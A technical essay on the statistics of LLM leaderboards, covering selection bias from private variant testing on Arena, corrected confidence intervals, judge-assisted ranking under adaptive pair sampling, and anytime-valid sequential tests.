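Suppose a company enters $N$ identical copies of a model, and each copy's score equals the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard error $\sigma$. On average, the highest score is too high by $a_N\sigma$, where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal errors. The value of $a_N$ is 1.54 for ten copies and 2.25 for fifty. About 2,500 votes per copy against evenly matched opponents give a standard error of 7 points, so the best of ten copies scores about 11 points too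 high and the best of fifty about 16.

Real variants differ in quality as well. If their true scores vary around an average with standard deviation $\tau$, the winner's published score exceeds that average by

$$a_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}
=\underbrace{a_N\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{real gain}}
+\underbrace{a_N\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{error}} .$$

The two parts are proportional to the variances of quality and luck. The table uses a standard error of 7 points and compares identical variants with variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Coverage refers to the winner's ordinary 95% interval.

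| Variants tested | Identical: error | Identical: coverage | Different: real gain | Different: error | Different: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 78% | 29 | 4 | 93% |
| 27 | 14 | 50% | 38 | 5 | 91% |
| 50 | 16 | 28% | 42 | 5 | 90% |

When the variants differ more in quality, the published score is higher but also more accurate, because the winner is more likely to be the best variant. A company may fairly choose its best variant this way, as it may choose the best of several training methods, provided that rivals have the same opportunity and users get the variant that won.

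Llama 4 failed the second condition because Meta's leaderboard entry was an experimental version that it had customised to appeal to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena was adding the publicly available version to the leaderboard.

### The simulation and the live test

*The Leaderboard Illusion* proves that the best of several noisy scores has a higher expected value than a single score. The proof compares the winner with a typical variant, so the difference can include real gain as well as error. The same is true of the paper's simulation, in which a family of variants has an average score of 1,200. Testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, which requires the scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant has thousands of votes, nearly all of that spread comes from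 real differences between variants. A summary in the May 2025 revision still gives the gain as about 100 points from ten variants, which would require a standard deviation of 65 points.

The researchers also ran a small test on Arena. They entered two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Judging by the printed intervals, the gap is only 1.1 times its standard error, so it is unsurprising. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059. This gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, which suggests a real difference, but a single pair provides little evidence of how much variants usually differ.

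### Arena's reply

Arena objected mainly to the simulation. It said that the original plot took the maximum of normal random numbers without using the Bradley–Terry model, and that the result depended entirely on an arbitrarily chosen variance. The revised paper describes simulated battles and a Bradley–Terry fit, but the assumed spread of true scores still largely determines the result.

Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the error from picking the best of $M$ variants follows a known law,

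$$\text{error}\approx C\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of battles per variant and $C$ is a constant. Quadrupling the votes therefore halves the error, while adding variants increases it only slowly. The note describes a simulation of identical submissions, initialised with real Arena data. Arena put the resulting error at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

The appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses the same law for identical variants and gets 17.7 points for the same case. It uses the approximation $a_N\approx\sqrt{2\log N}$, which gives 2.80 for fifty variants. The exact value is 2.25, which would give 14 points. Ties may explain some of the remaining gap, because counting a tie as half a win for each side reduces the variance of the votes. If a third of the votes were ties, the calculation would give about 12 points.

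The two sides were fairly close on the error but disagreed much more about whether to count real differences between variants. Arena was right that noise alone could not add 50 or 100 points at its usual vote counts, and that finding a better variant is a legitimate use of a benchmark. Singh and colleagues were also right that a company with many private entries has an advantage over a company with one, and that readers cannot judge the error in a winning score without knowing how many variants lost. Even 11 points can change the order of closely ranked models.

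The error is larger when votes are scarce. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) resampled 4,676 Arena matches and found a boost of 32 to 56 points for the best of 27 entries, depending on how the evaluation was set up. Those figures apply to that small sample, whereas the median model has 3,464 votes of its own at launch.

Arena also said that selection bias quickly disappears as new votes arrive. If Arena pools old and new votes, an error of 11 points after 3,000 votes falls to about 7 after 2,000 new votes and about 1 after 27,000. The score is therefore least reliable at launch, when it probably gets the most publicity.

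On access, Arena replied that any company could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. It also denied that the policy was secret. LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, had announced anonymous testing of unreleased models with private results. But Arena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that companies could test multiple variants, so the policy had been less clear about this than about private testing itself.

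The dispute over open models was mostly about which models count as open. Arena criticised an estimate that open-source models received 8.8% of the data, because the estimate excluded models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose licences are more restrictive. The revised paper lists those models separately at 29.7%. The two groups total 38.5%, close to Arena's figure of 40.9%.

### New votes, disclosure and conditional intervals

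For companies that had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena promised to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived after the model's release. Neither threshold appears in the rule for "preliminary" scores in Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as stored in October 2026. That version also sets no fixed limit on how many variants a company can test and does not commit Arena to publishing the number tested.

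A label warns readers but doesn't correct the score. The simplest correction is to use the private votes only to choose the winner, and then score it on new votes alone. Errors in the new votes didn't affect the choice, so the new score is not inflated, however many variants the company tried. The score is less precise, however, because it leaves out the private votes. After 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones, the standard error is about 7.8 points from the new votes alone, compared with 4.9 for an ordinary sample of 5,000. The company must also be unable to withdraw the model after seeing the new votes, or it could start selecting again. Arena's policy bars companies from stopping the test of a public model once it has begun.

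*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends permanently publishing every variant's score and limiting how many variants a company can test, for example to three at a time. With a standard error of 7 points, the highest score among three identical variants is about 6 points too high on average. Disclosing only the number of variants tested, $N$, would also help. In the normal model, the average error is greatest when all the variants are identical, so readers could use $N$ to calculate an upper limit for it.

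If Arena published the losing scores too, statisticians could correct the winner's confidence interval without new votes. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) reviews methods for this kind of problem. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains one by Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey, which conditions on the winner having won. The winner's score must then be above the runner-up's, so if the errors are independent, it follows a normal curve cut off below the runner-up's score. The ends of the 95% interval are the true scores that would put the observed score at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that truncated curve.

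With a standard error of 7 points, a winner 21 points ahead of the runner-up gets nearly the ordinary interval, about 14 points either way. If the lead is 7 points, the interval extends from 28 points below the winner's estimated score to 14 above it. If the lead is 0.7 points, it extends from more than 250 points below to 7 above. A much worse model, if it won at all, would also have won narrowly, so a narrow win does little to rule out a low true score.

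Andrews and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid interval that combines the conditional interval with a wider one covering all the candidates at once. For fifty independent scores, the wider interval would extend about 23 points either way. Combining the two prevents the extreme widths, but *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the hybrid guarantees coverage only on average over all possible winners, not for each winner separately.

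*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains when conditioning is worthwhile. In a simple test, the conditional method rejects when the smallest p-value is below $\alpha$ times the second smallest, where $\alpha$ is the allowed error rate. If 27 variants are all exactly as good as the rival, the smallest of the other p-values is typically around 1/27. The threshold is then roughly $\alpha/27$, about the same as in an ordinary correction for 27 tests. Conditioning can do better only if some variants are clearly worse than the rival.

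Another option is to add a little randomness to the choice of winner. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* that this gives shorter intervals than existing methods and selects models nearly as good as those picked by score alone. But a company would have to accept that it might release its second-best variant. Because Arena keeps collecting new votes, a fresh score based on those votes seems better than any of these corrections.

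### How many hidden variants could a lead survive?

Readers of past leaderboards usually have neither new votes nor the scores of the variants that weren't selected. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (September 2026), Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead statistically unconvincing.

They test the hypothesis that none of a company's $k$ variants is truly better than a fixed rival. A large lead is most likely under this hypothesis if every variant is exactly as good as the rival. With each score scaled to have a standard error of 1, the probability that the best variant leads by more than $m$ is then

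$$1-\mathbb E_G\bigl[\Phi(u)^k\bigr],\qquad u=\frac{m-G}{\sqrt{1-\rho_w}} .$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the correlation between two variants' errors, and $\rho_b$ is the correlation between a variant's error and the rival's. $G$ is the error common to all the variants' leads over the rival, and it is normal with mean 0 and variance $1+\rho_w-2\rho_b$. Given $G$, the $k$ leads are independent, so the $k$th power is the probability that none exceeds $m$.

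Similar variants tend to fail the same benchmark questions, so their scores are correlated and choosing the best one benefits less from chance. With 27 variants and $\rho_b=0.5$, a lead must exceed 2.68 standard errors if the variants' correlation is 0.56, but only 2.31 if it is 0.86. Without hidden variants, the threshold would be 1.64. The Bonferroni correction, which is valid whatever the correlation, gives a threshold of 2.90.

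The relevant correlation is between the variants' overall scores, and it can be much lower than the correlation across individual questions. In one family of five fine-tuned models, the question-level correlation was about 0.90 but the score correlation was only 0.46. The score gave equal weight to a mathematics test with 1,319 questions and a general knowledge test with 14,042. The mathematics test was noisier and produced 91% of the score's variance, and the models agreed much less on it. Resampling whole subjects in the general knowledge test, instead of individual questions, raised the score correlation to 0.92. The score correlation therefore also depends on which population of questions the benchmark represents.

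Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 leads between neighbouring models from different organisations on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six benchmarks. Only three leads passed even an ordinary significance test that made no allowance for hidden variants. The top model's lead of 2.61 standard errors would remain significant with up to 17 hidden variants if the correlation were at least 0.56, or with up to eight after allowing for uncertainty in the estimated inputs. With 27 hidden variants, it would remain significant only if the correlation were at least 0.85.

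Arena is a harder case because each variant has its own battles. Using 135,632 public battles among 52 models, Yang and Chen found correlations close to zero between scores of models from the same company, so each extra variant adds almost as much chance of a lucky high score as an independent attempt. The top model led by 2.47 standard errors, which is significant under an ordinary test but not under one that allows for 27 hidden variants. Their thresholds for uncorrelated scores suggest that the lead would remain significant with about ten. The experimental Llama 4 model was in the top ten, but it led the next model by only one standard error, which is too little to be convincing even without private testing.

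These calculations assume that the company fixed its list of variants before seeing any results. If it used votes on the first few to design later ones, the guarantee no longer applies. Yang and Chen therefore suggest that leaderboard operators ask companies for the number of variants and a record of how they fixed the list.

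## A 2026 test of interval coverage under four ways of choosing pairs

The 2024 Arena paper left open whether its confidence intervals stay reliable when earlier votes determine which models are compared next. In November 2026, Sargent and colleagues tested this in simulations with four rules for choosing pairs. The test centered on their own method, Prediction-Powered Ranking (PP-Rank), which combines weighted human votes with cheaper predictions from an LLM judge, a language model that estimates which answer people would prefer.

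### Correcting a judge with human votes

An AI judge can rate tens of thousands of battles at little cost, but its average rating is biased if its preferences differ from people's. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring that bias on a smaller set of cases with real outcomes and subtracting it.

Suppose a judge prefers model A in 70% of 30,000 battles that no person has rated. In another 1,000 battles, drawn at random from the same population, the judge prefers A 71% of the time and people prefer it 62% of the time. The judge overstates A by 9 points, so the corrected win rate is 61%. In general, with $N$ unrated and $n$ rated battles, the estimate is

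$$\hat\theta=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_i)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i-\lambda f(X_i)\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the judge's prediction, $Y_i$ is the human vote, and $\tilde X_i$ and $X_i$ are the unrated and rated battles. The two judge terms have equal and opposite expectations, so a bad judge causes no bias.

Because a bad judge can still add noise, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) introduced a weight $\lambda$ in *PPI++*. It is estimated from the data and is close to 1 for a good judge and close to 0 for a useless one. They also noted that for a simple average, one value of $\lambda$ gives the AIPW estimate used in bandit experiments. With the best $\lambda$, the variance falls by a fraction $\rho^2/(1+n/N)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the votes. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 votes in the example would give as precise an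 estimate as about 1,320 votes without the judge.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the predictions must be independent of the data used for inference. If developers had trained the judge on the same 1,000 votes, it would match them unusually well, and its measured bias would be too small.

Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied PPI++ to 16,000 Arena votes on 20 models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this was equivalent to having 20% to 25% more human votes. They warned that the intervals may fail if evaluators don't choose the rated cases uniformly at random. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, used the same approach to build rank sets, also for pairs picked uniformly at random, a condition that adaptive sampling breaks.

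### PP-Rank's equation and assumptions

PP-Rank adds a judge to the weighted Bradley–Terry fit that Guo and Xu's method provides. The scores $\theta$ solve

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a}\lambda_a\,g\bigl(\tilde X_i,a,f_a(\tilde X_i);\theta\bigr)+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{g\bigl(X_t,A_t,Y_t;\theta\bigr)-\lambda_{A_t}\,g\bigl(X_t,A_t,f_{A_t}(X_t);\theta\bigr)}{\pi_t(A_t)}=0 .$$

As before, $A_t$ is the pair in battle $t$, $\pi_t(A_t)$ is its propensity, and $g$ measures how far a result is from the predicted win probability. In the first part, the judge rates every pair on every unrated prompt, so the sampling rule doesn't affect this part. The second part corrects the judge with human votes, again divided by the propensity. If every $\lambda_a$ is zero, only the weighted human votes remain.

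The weights $\lambda_a$ can differ between pairs, because a judge may be good at comparing two chatbots and poor at comparing two others. PP-Rank estimates the weights from the data to minimise the total variance of the scores. In large samples, this variance is never higher than it would be with human votes alone. The judge helps most with rarely shown pairs, because their large inverse propensity multiplies only the part of each vote that the judge did not predict.

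The guarantee does not require the Bradley–Terry model to be true, but it has other conditions:

- The sampling probabilities must settle as votes accumulate. A rule that favours the top five models may violate this if the fifth and sixth are tied.
- Every pair must keep a minimum probability, and the platform must know the probabilities it used.
- The platform must choose each pair without any information about the coming vote beyond the prompt and past data.
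- Prompts and preferences must come from one unchanging population, and the unrated prompts must be a separate sample from it.
- No model may be certain to beat another, because its score could then be infinite.

The intervals are valid at a planned sample size, but not under continuous monitoring.

### From score gaps to ranks

In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) explain that rank sets built from separate intervals for each score can be too wide or miss the true rank too often. Sargent and colleagues therefore compute intervals for all the gaps between scores at once.

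Ten models have 45 pairwise gaps between their scores. If the scores are independent and equally precise, simultaneous 90% intervals for these gaps extend 2.92 standard errors of the gap on each side, compared with 1.64 for a single gap. Two models' separate 90% intervals stop overlapping when the gap exceeds only 2.33 of these standard errors.

PP-Rank certifies that one model beats another if the interval for their gap lies entirely above zero. It then counts these certified differences to get each model's rank set, as Neuhof and Benjamini's method does. If all 45 intervals contain their true gaps, every rank set contains its model's true rank. The same sets show which models certainly belong in the top three or any other top group.

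### The coverage results

The main experiment used UltraFeedback-Extended, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts with answers from ten models and scores from ten LLM judges. Sargent and colleagues averaged the judges' scores and used the average as a single judge. They simulated human votes with Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score answers. Each vote went to the answer with the higher reward-model score, or was recorded as a tie if the two scores were close. About 27.5% of votes were ties.

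Each trial had 10,000 battles with simulated votes and another 30,000 prompts that only the judge rated. The target was the set of Bradley–Terry scores fitted to every comparison of every pair on every prompt. The researchers ran 1,000 trials and tested four sampling rules, each of which picked a pair uniformly at random 10% of the time. For the other 90%:

- The greedy rule chose a pair from the five models with the highest current scores.
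- The uncertainty rule favoured pairs with small score gaps, in inverse proportion to the gap.
- Arena's 2024 rule spread battles almost evenly.
- A variant of Arena's 2025 policy gave the top three models triple weight, so two of them met each other nine times as often as two lower-ranked models did.

For each method, the table gives the lowest coverage among the 45 gaps. The intervals are ordinary 90% intervals for single gaps.

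| Sampling rule | Votes, unweighted | Votes with IPW | Judge only | PPI++ | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Arena 2024 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arena 2025 variant | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.88 |

The values of 0.87 and 0.88 are about as good as one could expect, because even if every interval's true coverage were exactly 90%, chance variation over 1,000 trials would put the lowest of 45 measured values at around 0.88.

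The judge-only column shows the danger of relying only on a large sample of judge opinions. The intervals are very narrow but centered on the wrong number, and for at least one gap the interval almost never contained the target.

PPI++ did worse than ignoring the judge, probably because its two judge terms no longer cancel. Suppose the judge overstates A's win rate against B by 10 points but estimates A's win rate against C correctly. If A meets both equally often in the unrated battles, the judge overstates A's average by 5 points. If A meets B eight times as often as C in the human data, the correction is almost 9 points. PPI++ then subtracts too much, even if the Bradley–Terry model describes the human votes perfectly.

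Interval coverage was good under Arena's 2024 rule even without weights, although the version tested included the extra 10% of random battles. The result for the 2025 variant is more worrying for unweighted analyses, because favouring three leading models by a factor of three is a fairly mild preference.

### An interval around the wrong ranking

Much of the loss of coverage in the unweighted fit comes from estimating a different target. Coverage fell sharply under the rules that made the mix of pairs uneven. The unweighted intervals maintained their coverage under the 2024 rule, which also reacts to every vote but keeps the mix nearly even.

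If the whole shortfall in coverage comes from a fixed error in the centre of the interval, more votes would make it worse. Coverage of 40% would then mean that the estimate for the worst gap is off by 1.9 standard errors. Four times as many votes would halve the standard error but leave the error in the estimate unchanged, so coverage would drop below 2%. By the same calculation, coverage for the 2025 variant would drop from 72% to about 32%.

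A second simulation by Sargent and colleagues, with four models, makes the mechanism easier to see. On any given prompt the votes follow Bradley–Terry exactly, but the models' strengths vary with the prompt. One model is a specialist, excellent on some prompts and poor on others, and another is an all-rounder. From the published settings, one can work out approximate win rates over all prompts:

| | Against the other strong model | Against the third model | Against the fourth model |
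|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 56% | 68% | 74% |
| All-rounder | 44% | 76% | 86% |

When all pairs count equally, the all-rounder ranks first because it does better against the weaker models. It scores 0.63 to the specialist's 0.54, a lead of 16 points on the chess rating scale. But a greedy rule that mostly matches the two leaders, with 10% of battles chosen at random, samples that pair 55 times as often as any other. The unweighted fit then depends almost entirely on the two leaders' head-to-head record and puts the specialist about 43 points ahead.

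Real preferences also vary with the prompt. Avelar Menendez and colleagues used about 55,000 Arena comparisons to estimate model scores that depend on prompt length. The estimated order of the five models they highlighted changed as prompts got longer, and several of the five could no longer be told apart on long prompts.

### What targeting and the judge add

Adaptive sampling helped when it was aimed only at identifying the best model. Sargent and colleagues compared uniform sampling with a rule that, 90% of the time, chose a pair including at least one model not yet confirmed or ruled out as the best. After 10,000 battles, they checked whether the rank sets correctly certified the best model and ruled out the other nine.

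| Sampling | Estimate | Best model certified |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Votes with IPW | 38% |
| Targeted | Votes with IPW | 52% |
| Targeted | PP-Rank | 74% |

These figures come from 200 trials, so each has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. In the earlier three-model calculation, weighting eliminated the benefit of extra battles between A and B because both models had few battles with C. The targeted rule can avoid this problem because it gives a model with an uncertain score more battles against every opponent.

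Using the judge also improved the results under the greedy rule. Compared with weighted votes alone, PP-Rank cut the mean squared error of the scores by 36% and the width of their intervals by 19%. Rank sets shrank by only 10%, from an average width of 2.07 to 1.87, because a narrower interval changes a rank set only if it newly excludes zero. PP-Rank recovered the exact order of all ten models in 36% of trials, up from 29%. For statements of moderate difficulty, such as whether a particular model is among the bottom three, the average certification rate rose from 53% to 69%.

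### How rarely can a pair appear?

An evaluator can also use the judge to save money instead of narrowing the intervals. In the four-model simulation, the models cost \$40, \$3, \$0.16 and \$0.07 per million tokens. A battle involving the most expensive model costs over 170 times as much as one between the two cheapest, so most of the bill comes from random exploration.

PP-Rank can use a lower exploration floor than weighted votes and still have the same worst-case variance. In the worst case, every pair appears only as often as the floor guarantees, and the variance of the human correction is roughly inversely proportional to the floor. If the judge removes 30% of that variance, the floor can be about 30% lower.

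| Judge's correlation with true win probabilities | Cost saved |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

Precision stayed the same or improved slightly in every row. The savings fall quickly as the judge gets worse, so a merely decent judge won't save much.

Human votes are needed even with an excellent judge. Sargent and colleagues prove this for a pair whose win probability is the same on every prompt and is neither 0 nor 1. If the pair's sampling probability tends to zero, the error of a regular estimate of its win rate can't shrink at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ battles. "Regular" means that the estimate behaves stably when the true win rate changes slightly. This excludes estimates such as always answering 50%, which is exactly right if the true rate is 50% and wrong otherwise.

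For example, suppose the probability of choosing the pair in battle $t$ is $1/\sqrt t$. The pair gets about 200 votes in the first 10,000 battles and about 2,000 in the first million, so the standard error for an even match falls from 3.5 percentage points to 1.1. With a constant probability of 2%, the pair would also get about 200 votes in the first 10,000 battles, but it would have about 20,000 after a million, and the standard error would be 0.35 points.

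The estimate can still converge when the probability shrinks, but it does so more slowly unless the judge predicts every individual vote correctly, which makes the human correction always zero. Predicting the exact probability that people prefer A does not prevent the slowdown, because individual votes still vary around that probability.

### An alternative without Bradley–Terry

Frauen and colleagues take another route with DMLRank, which uses debiased machine learning. The evaluator first defines a target $F(\mu(x))$ from the win probabilities $\mu(x)$ on each prompt $x$, then averages it over prompts. A machine-learning model estimates the probabilities, and human votes correct the resulting scores:

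$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[F(\hat\mu(x_i))+\sum_{a}D_a(x_i)\,\frac{R_{ia}}{e_a(x_i)}\,\bigl(Y_{ia}-\hat\mu_a(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $R_{ia}$ is 1 if a person compared the pair of models $a$ on prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise, $Y_{ia}$ is that person's vote, and $e_a(x_i)$ is the probability of collecting that vote. The factor $D_a$ measures how much an error in that pair's win probability changes the target. If the target is an average win rate, $D_a$ is the same for every pair. If the target is a score based on log-odds, an error changes it about five times as much at a win probability of 95% as at 50%.

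DMLRank uses an LLM judge's judgment as another input to the machine-learning model, which can learn when that judgment is reliable. To avoid overfitting, the evaluator trains the model on one part of the data and uses it to make predictions on another.

In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 prompts, the corrected 95% intervals had coverage between 0.85 and 0.97, with the lowest values for Bradley–Terry-type scores. Intervals based on uncorrected machine-learning predictions had coverage between 0.05 and 0.20. A version that assumed the Bradley–Terry model was more precise when votes followed that model, but did worse when they did not.

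The two methods can rank the same models differently, even when both report Bradley–Terry-type scores. DMLRank averages the log-odds over prompts, while PP-Rank fits scores to average win rates. In the four-model example, DMLRank's target would put the specialist first by 174 points, and PP-Rank's target puts it second by 16. The specialist is overwhelmingly likely to win on prompts that suit it. Log-odds reflect the size of that advantage, but a win rate can't go above 100%. The win-rate target seems more natural for someone who will send each model a typical mix of prompts and wants to please users as often as possible.

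DMLRank's theory also assumes that the probabilities of choosing each pair may depend on the prompt, but not on votes collected earlier in the same study. Frauen and colleagues derive the best such rule, which favours pairs that people disagree about, that matter most to the target, and that cost little. An evaluator can compute this rule beforehand using old votes or a judge. In their test it lowered the error by 4% to 15% compared with random collection, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. An evaluator whose probabilities react to incoming votes needs a theory like PP-Rank's.

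### Simulated voters and real ones

The votes in the ten-model experiment came from a reward model that always prefers the same answer in a given pair. People often disagree, and no judge can predict this noise, so PP-Rank's gains would probably be smaller on a live platform than in the simulation. In the simulation, PP-Rank reduced squared error by 36%, which is equivalent to having about 55% more votes. Boyeau and colleagues gained the equivalent of 20% to 25% more votes with real Arena votes, though the comparison is rough because their judge and sampling were different.

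Reward models can also differ systematically from people. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) compares 280,737 Arena votes with predictions by a reward model trained by Arena. Intervals computed by treating the predictions as votes had a nominal coverage of 90%, but they contained the human win rate for only 19% of 73 models and the human Bradley–Terry score for about 73% of 30 models. When the researchers corrected each model's win rate using the typical gap between votes and predictions for the other models, coverage of the win rate rose to 91.8%. This correction could give a new model a provisional score before anyone has voted on it, if the reward model errs on it about as much as on older ones.

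A mismatch between reward models and people doesn't undermine the coverage results for IPW and PP-Rank, because their guarantees hold whatever voters prefer. The guarantees do require voters to behave consistently and the platform to record their votes. Sargent and colleagues leave for future work the cases where preferences change or judges keep learning from incoming votes.

Visitors who leave without voting are another problem. If people are evenly split between A and B, but 80% of those who prefer A vote and only 60% of those who prefer B do, A gets 57% of the votes. The pair's propensity doesn't reflect this difference in voting rates. Frauen and colleagues acknowledge that debiasing can't remove the bias caused by votes missing for reasons like this.

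The ten-model experiment also doesn't test larger leaderboards. Under its greedy rule, each of the 35 pairs outside the top five got about 22 of the 10,000 battles. With fifty models, the same rule would give most pairs less than one battle on average, so a leaderboard of that size would need far more votes or a more even sampling rule for the large-sample theory to be reliable.

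## Leaderboards that are watched while votes arrive

PP-Rank's intervals are valid at a sample size the evaluator fixes in advance, but people who run leaderboards usually keep checking the scores as votes arrive.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated repeated checking of a leaderboard with six equally good models that answered 2,000 questions. After every ten questions (200 times), an evaluator computed rank sets in the standard way, from pairwise tests corrected for the number of pairs. Because the models were tied, any claim that one was better than another was false. The nominal error rate was 5%, but 30% to 51% of runs produced at least one false claim, depending on the pairwise test used.

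The correction for many pairs worked as intended when a single look was planned in advance, with only 3.3% to 3.6% of runs having a false claim. The additional false claims came from the other 199 looks. The error rate is also highest when models are exactly tied. When each model was 0.4 percentage points better than the next, the error rate under constant looking was 4.6% with one test and 11.7% with the other.

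### Evidence as winnings

Group-sequential trials solve this problem for a few scheduled looks at the data. For unlimited looks, statisticians use an argument about gambling, which an article in ERCIM News traces to the probability theorists Jean Ville and Joseph Doob, the information theorist John Kelly, and Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins, who worked on sequential analysis.

Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at even odds that model A will beat model B. Before battle $t$ the gambler stakes a fraction $\lambda_t$ of their current wealth, and afterwards the wealth is

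$$E_t=E_{t-1}\bigl(1+\lambda_t(2Y_t-1)\bigr),\qquad E_0=1,$$

where $Y_t$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. A gambler who always stakes half multiplies their wealth by 1.5 after each win and by 0.5 after each loss.

The null hypothesis is that A's true win rate against B, $p$, is at most 1/2. The expected multiplier is $1+\lambda_t(2p-1)$, which is at most 1 under the null. The gambler then can't expect to make money, whatever stakes they choose, so a large fortune is evidence that A is better.

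Ville's inequality, from 1939, says how strong that evidence is. If wealth starts at 1, never goes negative and never grows in expectation, then

$$P(E_t\ge 1/\alpha\text{ for some }t)\le\alpha .$$

To see why, suppose the gambler quits on first reaching \$20. Their expected final wealth is at most \$1. If they reached \$20 more than 5% of the time, those runs alone would raise the expectation above \$1. So an evaluator can check after every battle, declare A better as soon as the wealth reaches \$20, and still make a false declaration at most 5% of the time.

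A wealth process of this kind is an e-process for the null hypothesis. An e-process is any non-negative running measure of evidence that satisfies $\mathbb E[E_\tau]\le1$ under the null at every stopping time $\tau$. A stopping time is a rule for stopping that uses only results already seen.

A gambler who stakes half their wealth on each battle has 17.1 after seven straight wins and 25.6 after an eighth, which is past the threshold. An evaluator who had planned exactly five battles could have declared A better after five straight wins, because an even match produces them only 3.1% of the time. The betting test needs three more wins but lets the evaluator stop at any moment. A gambler who stakes everything each time also needs just five straight wins, but a single loss reduces their wealth to zero, where it stays regardless of later votes.

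A leaderboard of ten models has 90 ordered pairs, counting "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" separately. The simplest way to keep the chance of any false claim below 5% is to divide the 5% equally among the pairs, which raises the wealth threshold for each pair to 1,800. Reaching that threshold at half stakes takes 19 straight wins. The threshold is 90 times as high as for a single pair, but the number of wins needed is less than two and a half times as large, because each win multiplies the wealth.

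### How much to stake

The stake never affects validity, but a bad one can make the test useless. Suppose A wins 60% of its battles. On average, the logarithm of the wealth then changes by

$$0.6\log(1+\lambda)+0.4\log(1-\lambda)$$

per battle. At half stakes this is −0.034, so the gambler is eventually ruined, although A really is better. Staking half works in the long run only if A wins more than 63% of the time. The best stake is $2p-1$, or 20% here, and with it the wealth reaches 20 after about 150 battles on average.

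Because nobody knows $p$ beforehand, Khosravi and Huo average the wealth of five gamblers who stake fixed fractions of 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50%. An average of e-processes is also an e-process, and this average is never less than a fifth of the richest gambler's wealth. A gambler can also change the stake during the evaluation, as long as they choose each stake before seeing the result of the battle.

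This fixed list of stakes can't separate the most closely matched models. On a benchmark where answers are right or wrong, a bet is decided only when exactly one of the two models is right. If the better model is right on less than 50.75% of those questions, even the gambler staking 3% loses money in the long run, and the evaluation may never establish that the model is better.

### Confidence sequences

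Betting also gives intervals. For every possible win rate $m$, set up a pair of gamblers, one betting that the true rate is above $m$ and the other that it is below, and average their wealth:

$$E_t(m)=\tfrac12\prod_{s\le t}\bigl(1+\lambda(Y_s-m)\bigr)+\tfrac12\prod_{s\le t}\bigl(1-\lambda(Y_s-m)\bigr).$$

The evaluator crosses out $m$ for good once this average reaches $1/\alpha$. The values left after each battle form a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, all contain the true rate. The evaluator doesn't need to correct for testing infinitely many values of $m$, because an interval misses the true rate only if the evaluator has crossed that rate out.

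*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) and *CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues) apply anytime-valid methods to scoring a single model. Checking the results repeatedly makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable in that setting too.

Early stopping biases the average, and a confidence sequence does not remove that bias. The operators of a leaderboard that may stop at any time should therefore report the interval and treat the average with caution.

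### Choosing the next pair from past votes

On a leaderboard, each ordered pair of models has its own gambler. When the platform shows A and B, the gambler betting on A against B updates their wealth, and gamblers whose pairs are not shown keep theirs unchanged.

The platform can choose the next pair by any rule based on past votes. If A is no better than B, the expected multiplier for the gambler backing A is at most 1 when the platform shows that pair and exactly 1 when it doesn't. The gambler's wealth therefore can't grow in expectation, and Ville's inequality still applies. Showing A and B more often after A has a lucky start gives the gambler more bets, but none with a positive expected profit.

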